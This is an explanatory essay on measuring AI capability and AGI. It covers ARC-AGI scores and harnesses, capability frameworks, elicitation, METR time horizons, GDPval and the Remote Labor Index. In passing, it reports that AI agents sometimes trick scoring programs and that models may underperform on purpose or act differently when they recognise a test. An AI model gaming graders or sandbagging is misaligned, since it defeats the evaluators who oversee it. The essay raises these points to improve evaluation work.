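The test he built in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few example grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or schooling, so solvers start with roughly equal prior knowledge, and every puzzle is different, so memorizing old answers does not help. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Both are now largely solved. The winning entry in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

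Some of that progress may come from training data rather than greater intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, referred to the colors by the correct code numbers, although its instructions had not mentioned the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the ones it solves, so that the model has little left to work out during the test.

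ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and is not told how to win. Designers could use only ideas that people seem to have from infancy, such as that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and made them different from the 25 public ones so that practicing on those would not help much.

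The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and time spent thinking does not affect it. For each level, testers divide the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions for people who completed the level, by the number the AI took, and then square the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, because a player can sometimes get through the early ones by luck.

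The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard. A typical person can't solve them all; OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. The selection also favors people, because it excluded games that baffled them even if machines would have found those games easy.

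When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model reached 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their games to find out why. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another in 37 actions, which made it look as if it understood the game, but it wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character. It kept this belief on the second level and never recovered.

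### One model, two scores

By July 2026 the best verified score on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, was still only 7.8%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This puzzled the company because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attributed much of the low score to the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

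Bigio and Sanders kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and had the system summarize a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Neither change gave the model any information about the games. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. They argued that this was the fairer test, since OpenAI trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in its products.

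The gap was more striking with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With a second harness, which kept Astra's reasoning between requests and summarized long histories, the best score was 99.9%. The 62.7% run used the maximum reasoning effort and the 99.9% run did not, but Astra also scored 98.6% with the second harness at maximum effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with that harness.

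News reports, including one by the technology site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this and gave the fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%. But the headline overstates the harness's effect. The model also made a large difference, since Sol got only 38.3% with the same kind of help in OpenAI's experiment, on easier games than the ones Astra played.

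ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some while looking at only three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness's builders had evidently supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others, so the score partly measured their own intelligence. The foundation therefore wanted every model to use the same plain interface, and it thought a future AGI should manage without special help.

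This argument works well against a harness designed for the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that guides models to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. They reported about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, without changing the models. Much of that method came from the researchers. The argument is weaker against OpenAI's settings, which any customer can use for any task. A person who forgot every thought she hadn't written down would also play worse, and few people would blame her intelligence. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while OpenAI's settings are better for measuring how well the system that customers use can learn. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

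Scores have continued to rise. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the second harness. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, a result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Much smaller systems also do well. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an openly available model, one graphics processor and no internet connection. It learned each game by testing guesses and keeping files of confirmed and rejected rules. But Frieder built it for this contest, so by ARC Prize's reasoning its score is weaker evidence of general intelligence than a similar score from a model without special preparation.

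With the second harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even when they could finish the games. Astra did cost more than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the testers cost less than $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Whether the higher cost counts against Astra's intelligence depends on the definition used. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, and Legg and Hutter would not have counted cost either.

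The foundation still does not regard Astra as AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said at the launch, before seeing the result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are a narrow sample. They have fixed rules, a definite goal and a small world, and most human work has none of these. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry that Chollet's whole approach may end up measuring a talent for one type of puzzle. These are good reasons not to infer AGI from the score, but the result should not be dismissed, because Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as the people who had tried them.

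### Levels and domains

A measure can also assess abilities separately to show where a system is strong or weak. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed *Levels of AGI*, a grid that classifies systems by performance and breadth. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches at least the top 10% of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" one matches at least the top 1%, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level can apply to a narrow or a general system. The protein-folding program AlphaFold was a superhuman narrow system, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT was an emerging general one.

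The grid separates generality from skill, which many arguments about AGI confuse. It is close to the capability framing because it describes what systems can do, not how they do it. It also includes part of Chollet's idea, since it requires general systems to be able to learn new skills. But a system can count as a competent AGI if it reaches the median on *most* cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues gave no fixed list of tasks, so their levels are as hard to check as CeSIA's percentages.

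*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. To count as AGI, a system has to have at least as wide a range of mental abilities as such a person and be at least as good at using them. The paper takes its ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The tasks are often simple, such as answering whether it takes longer to make a sandwich than to bake bread, or recalling the gist of a story.

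| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

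The rows are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, so it resembled Drexler's expert with amnesia. Scores for newer models are hard to find. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published a year earlier. Those scores are of little use for judging current systems, given how much models have improved at mathematics and reasoning since GPT-5.

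Weighting the ten domains equally is an important choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. It earns 9 points for speed, but he doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an ordinary average, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Under another standard average, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5 would get 0 instead of 57, because a single zero makes the product zero.

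Hendrycks and colleagues also chose which domains to include. The version of the theory they adapted has 16 broad abilities, and they left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. That is reasonable for software, but tests designed for people may not suit machines even in the remaining ten. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that human intelligence tests assume the person taking them is not just a collection of special programs for answering test questions, while a computer could be exactly that and be useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this danger by specifying abilities instead of a fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can use new and better tests. They also say that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

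### Tasks, weights and learning

All of these measures are built from tasks. The environments in Legg and Hutter's sum are tasks with rewards, ARC-AGI-3 consists of games, and the ten domains are groups of questions and exercises. A test of whether a model can repair software could be an item in any of them except ARC-AGI-3, which deliberately excludes acquired knowledge. So the intelligence framing, in its exact forms, starts from the same kind of evidence as the capability framing and does not measure something hidden behind performance.

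Most of the measures add a rule for combining the results. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, and Hendrycks and colleagues give ten domains equal weight. Such a rule lets evaluators rank systems that are good at different things, but the ranking can change with the rule, as it did for the specialist and the generalist. Publishing the separate scores along with the total largely solves this, because readers who care more about memory than speed can apply their own weights.

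Chollet's measure adds information that even a complete table of skills would leave out. Two models might score the same on every task in the table, though one had practiced all of them and the other none. They would probably perform very differently on a new task, and an evaluator could find this out only by giving both models something unfamiliar and recording how much experience each needed. The result could still be stated as a capability. For example, GPT-6 Astra can learn a new grid game in fewer actions than the median person who finished it, when its reasoning is kept between moves.

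## What it means for an AI system to have a capability

Whether GPT-6 Astra can learn a new grid game depends on what "can" means. A tester observes only particular answers to particular questions. A person can have an ability without showing it, as a French speaker does while she is asleep, and a student who guesses one right answer may not know the subject. Supporters of the capability framing nevertheless assume that tests can settle claims about what a system can do. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), for example, calls capability, unlike intelligence, "clearly observable and measurable".

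In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) adapted an old idea about human abilities to AI. Roughly, having a capability means that a model would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They spent most of the paper making "reliably" and "tried" precise enough to use in a test.

### What a tester has to choose

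The main example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester needs a test, such as showing him a mixture of real and forged vases. Yuan dynasty vases would do only if they were similar enough to Ming ones. The tester also needs a success condition, which here is that Kevin's verdict matches what the tester already knows about the vase. Finally, there are the background conditions, such as the lighting, how long Kevin gets, and whether he may pick the vase up.

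A test of whether a language model can add works the same way. The questions are pairs of numbers, and the model succeeds if it gives the correct sum. The background conditions include the prompt, any tools, and the sampling procedure. Sampling matters because a language model only gives a score to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and a separate program uses the scores to pick one, often with some randomness. Harding and Sharadin use "model" to mean only the part that produces the scores. They treat this boundary as a convention that suits evaluators who keep the model fixed while they vary everything around it.

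A tester cannot always rely on a benchmark. A model can have a capability that no benchmark covers, such as organizing one particular person's calendar. A benchmark may also differ from the job. If a company wants to sort reviews of romantic comedies, a test on reviews of war films is weaker evidence than a test on reviews of romantic comedies.

### Luck, bad light and the number 57

A capability requires reliable success across a range of questions, so one right answer doesn't prove that a system has it. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM will occasionally give the right answer to a sum, but nobody would say that it can add. How reliable a system must be depends on the capability. For something like producing hate speech, a single situation in which a model does it may be cause for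 concern.

Failures can also mislead. Kevin may judge vases badly in a dim room or when distracted without having lost his expertise. Cognitive scientists call what he is able to do his *competence* and what he does on a given occasion his *performance*. The same distinction applies to models. Prompting a model to reason step by step, or showing it a few solved examples, improves its results on many tasks without changing the model.

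A model can also give right answers by coincidence. Suppose a user tells it to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has followed an instruction without adding the numbers. Kevin could also be right by coincidence if he had memorized these particular vases, or if he picked out the most worn ones and those happened to be the forgeries.

A system can do well on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another. Researchers found that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples designed so that those shortcuts would fail. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than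 chance on anyone else's, possibly because the tutor was reusing questions.

### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin give this definition: a model can do a task, tested in a particular way, if under some set of background conditions it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They do not assume that models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. They suggest checking this in two ways:

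- If the tester changes something that matters to the task, the output should change.
- If the tester changes something that does not matter, the output should stay the same.

If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change from 57 to 58 when the tester changes 23 to 24, and should stay 57 when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first check. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also answer 57, but it will probably fail the second check by giving a different number when the question is reworded. A model can be attempting the addition even if its answers are wrong. For example, one that answers 47, and then 48 when 23 becomes 24, still passes the first check.

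The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a way of testing the capability and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Put the questions to the model under each set.
4. Discard the outputs that are not attempts, using a check chosen in advance.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. If there is no such set, it does not.

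Capability differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it is free to choose. Training chatbots on people's preferences between answers makes the chatbots much less likely to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think that such training usually changes how often a model tries, and has little effect on whether it succeeds when it does try. In support, they point out that clever prompts and a little further training can bring the behavior back, so a model's refusal is not evidence that it lacks the capability.

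The two checks have limits, several of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. No test of behavior can separate two abilities that always produce the same behavior, such as real understanding of language and a perfect imitation of it. Some tasks also allow no harmless changes. In translation, for instance, any change to a sentence's wording may require a different translation. A model that deliberately adds one to every sum would pass both checks and look like a model that is merely bad at addition. Evaluators may have to examine the model's internal computation to tell such cases apart.

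The definition also allows any set of background conditions. A model doesn't show a capability by copying the answer from its prompt, because copying is not attempting the task. But a harness can supply much of a solution while the model still attempts the rest, as one early harness for the ARC-AGI-3 games did. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a model with very complex software around it as a new model. This would avoid crediting the original model with the software builders' work, but they don't specify exactly how complex the software must be.

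### Why "cannot" is harder to show

Under this definition, it is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A tester can show that a model has a capability by finding just one set of fair conditions under which it succeeds, but showing that it lacks the capability would require ruling out every such set, including those with prompts and tools that nobody has thought of yet. A single success may be convincing on a hard enough task, such as proving an open problem, because UNIFORM would practically never produce a correct proof. A hundred failures are less conclusive, because even under ideal conditions, a model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail a hundred independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty.

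A model's failures are evidence that it cannot do a task only if the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance. This effort, called *elicitation*, includes better prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses elicitation to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities, as its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains.

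In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much some simple changes in elicitation affect scores. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let each model process far more tokens than usual, had it summarize its earlier work when the record grew long, and allowed it to submit up to 999 answers to a task. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows the average rise in scores from the largest budget that testers typically use to the larger one used in the study.

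| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
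| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and the models differed widely. The two computing benchmarks already had large budgets, which may be why they gained so little. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because increasing the budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect. So a low score from a small budget may be badly misleading on one benchmark and nearly right on another, and testers can't tell which without trying a larger budget.

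On the benchmarks with right and wrong answers, McFadyen and colleagues scored generously, counting a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Whether that is fair depends on whether the user could recognize the right answer. Someone breaking into a computer network soon finds out whether an attack has worked, but a patient asking for medical advice may never find out which of several answers was best. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing the model to submit more answers raised its score by 25 points with feedback on whether it was right, and by 9 points without that feedback.

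AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve showing how success rises with the computing budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a network called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that no model could complete it.

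More elaborate elicitation does not always help. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an organization that tests AI agents, compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. It found that the companies' products did no better with the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. When several good methods give similar results and larger budgets stop helping, the claim that a model cannot do a task becomes more plausible, although a better method could still prove it wrong.

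Many published claims rest on much less effort. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. The median paper tested models that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, though the gap was only about a third as large among the few papers that dated their tests. Just over half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, disclosed whether that feature was on.

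Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a doctor who reads that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, based on a study that tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model, without reasoning or web search. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies with better models, so they cannot say how many of the studies' conclusions were wrong.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and AISI checks whether models can deliberately underperform in one.

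### Absent, partly present or robust

"Can" and "cannot" also leave out many cases in between. A capability is robustly present if the model succeeds across all the questions, wordings and difficulties that the claim covers. It is partly present if the model succeeds on only some of them, or in only some attempts. It is absent if it does not appear under any fair conditions.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a capability to the fragility of a wine glass. The glass is fragile even while it stands in a cupboard, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. An engineer measures fragility by finding the force at which things break. Similarly, an evaluator could measure a model's arithmetic by making the numbers longer and recording how its chance of success falls. To measure propensities, the evaluator would instead vary the incentives,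 including signs that someone is watching.

An average score can hide where a model succeeds and fails. Suppose two models each get half of a set of sums right. The first is always right up to five digits and always wrong beyond that, while the second is right half the time at every length. Someone who adds only three-digit numbers can depend on the first model but not the second. The wording of a question can matter as well as its difficulty. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) recommends asking each question in several ways, and finds that models with nearly the same score can differ in how reliably they answer when the phrasing changes.

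Measuring capabilities as Voudouris and colleagues propose requires knowing what makes a task hard for a model. In arithmetic, the number of digits is an obvious candidate, but researchers do not yet know which features make a cyberattack hard. If they did, they could test a model on harmless tasks with the same features and estimate how well it would do on dangerous ones.

Different decisions depend on different claims about a capability. A company that wants an AI system to handle payments needs a robust capability, while a criminal may need only a partial one. For example, if a model breaks into a network in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 88%. An official who wants to release a model without special safeguards needs evidence that the capability is absent. This claim is the hardest of the three to support,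 and some company safety policies depend on it.

### The model, its tools and its user

A language model may multiply two twelve-digit numbers incorrectly if it has to write the answer directly, but correctly if it can write and run a one-line program. Such a model cannot do the multiplication alone, but it can with a programming tool. To avoid confusing such claims, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify the exact system they tested, including its version and any further training, and to describe its settings, tools and computing budget separately.

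*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much the harness affects accuracy by running five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks such as finding facts online and reading files. One harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, so the way the work was organized may not explain the whole effect.

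Among the Anthropic models on the harder tasks, with spoiled runs excluded, the strongest gained the most from the harness, although Starace had expected the strongest models to depend on it least. Giving two models identical conditions may therefore hold one back more than the other. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each best, even if that means using different prompts.

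Software around a model can also take abilities away. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer, then on Harding and Sharadin's account the model would keep the general capability, but the filtered product would lack it. Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Claude Mythos 5.2, come close to this case.

What a model can do alone differs from what a person can do with its help. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malicious software with a model that could not write it alone, because they can try out its suggestions and combine the useful ones. A model can also correctly describe a laboratory procedure that a beginner is unable to carry out. Tests of the model alone can't reveal either outcome, so researchers have to study people, for example by giving the same job to one group with the model and another without it. Carro and colleagues class such studies as evaluations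 of impact rather than capability.

### How far tests can settle the matter

A test can settle a disagreement if both sides agree beforehand on what result would prove them wrong. They can usually do this for a claim about a capability, once they have chosen the questions, the conditions and the standard of success. If the claim is about intelligence, they may accept every test result and still disagree about how much each should count. Claims about capabilities are therefore easier to settle by testing, as Krakovna's argument requires.

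But making a capability claim easier to settle also narrows it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". Tests can measure that directly, but it is close to what Harding and Sharadin call performance. The more exactly a claim specifies the prompt, tools and budget, the less we can infer from it about what would happen with different ones. An official worried about misuse wants to know what anyone could get a model to do, but has to infer that from what a few testers managed.

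How much a test shows about a model's capabilities depends on the tester. In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) compare the problem to tossing a coin to decide who goes first in a game. The toss is random enough for a friend who is just watching, but not for one with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land. Similarly, a model may appear to have a capability when an evaluator asks a few standard questions, while an evaluator with more examples and better questions finds where it fails. They conclude that any claim about a model's intelligence or capabilities should specify who or what did the evaluating and with what resources. They also argue that as developers spend more on models, evaluators need to spend more on testing them. Otherwise, testers' failure to get a model to do something becomes weaker evidence that nobody can.

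## Tests built from real work

Some evaluators take tasks from people's work to try to make their results relevant outside the test. METR times professionals on software tasks and estimates how long a task, measured by the time professionals take, can get before an AI system fails half the time. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare AI work with the work of professionals in 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on projects that clients paid freelancers to do.

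These tests gave very different results for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that experts judged its GDPval work at least as good as a professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. METR first estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about 6.6 hours. The Center for AI Safety gives it a score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The results differ because the testers chose and judged the work differently.

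### Timing people on software tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from a second to many hours, and each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI.

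*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would in an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

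The AI system then attempts each task six times. METR looks for runs in which the system tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and corrects their scores. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(t)

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- p is the probability that the system succeeds, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The logarithm on the left is the natural one.
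- α reflects how capable the system is.
- β is the slope, or how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length.

The 50% horizon is the length at which p is one half. Suppose that it is 10 hours for some system and that β is 0.6. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Length of task for a person | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1.25 hours | 86% |
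| 2.5 hours | 77% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

At an 80% chance of success, the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. At the 50% horizon, the odds are even, and the logarithm is 0. The log odds rise by 0.6 each time the task's length halves, so they reach 1.386 after about 2.3 halvings. The 80% horizon is therefore 10 × 2<sup>−1.386/0.6</sup>, or about 2 hours.

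The same curve would put the 99% horizon at three minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate.

A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 10 hours, not to how long the system works. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

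*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a slope of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at about 8 hours.

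The longest horizons are the least certain. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them. If a system succeeds at most of the long tasks, few remain to show where it would start to fail. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

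Small statistical choices also matter more for the best models. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modeling mistake. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimated, so a one-week horizon probably depends more on experts' guesses than the 50-minute figure did.

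### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

METR's results are about software and closely related work. OpenAI built GDPval, released in September 2025, to sample a broader range of work. It started with nine large sectors of the American economy and chose occupations that have high total wages and involve mostly digital work, such as law, nursing, mechanical engineering and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, and OpenAI made 220 of them public. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing plan. The average task took a professional about seven hours.

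Other experts in the occupation then compare the AI's product with the professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 three months later and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Human graders can notice a clumsy layout or a tactless sentence that an automatic scorer would miss, but they differ in taste. OpenAI found that its experts agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, and its automated grader agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often.

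A win or tie shows only that the grader did not prefer the professional's work, not that a client would accept either product. A loss could mean anything from an ugly chart to a dangerous mistake. An average score of 83% could therefore be excellent for drafting marketing plans but inadequate for planning medical care, depending on what went wrong in the other 17%.

### Projects that clients paid for

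Under the Remote Labor Index's stricter standard, work passes only if a reasonable client would accept it. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance work because each project has a clear brief, a price and something to deliver. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, totaling more than 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. They came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

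The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, but the totals imply an average of about 25 hours and $600. A few large projects must account for much of the work. Since every project counts equally in the score, a system could complete 40% of the projects but a much smaller share of the paid work.

In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The freelancer had to provide a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's, and the AI passes if its work is at least as good. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional, and the ring would not have passed.

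The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025, when the original paper, *Remote Labor Index*, came out, to 41.3% by November 2026, or from six projects to 99. Anthropic reported the later score for Claude Fable 5.2.

The testers let each of the newer agents work on a project for up to 24 hours, while a second AI agent criticized its work until the second approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Such generous limits make sense if the aim is to find out what the system can do. But half of the projects paid $200 or less, so a client would also want to know how much was spent on each success.

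Hiring people to inspect these files is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on four older systems, then tested it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and people passed 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

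One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can misjudge work. The client had asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, and that kind of work is difficult for AI systems.

### Why one model can get such different results

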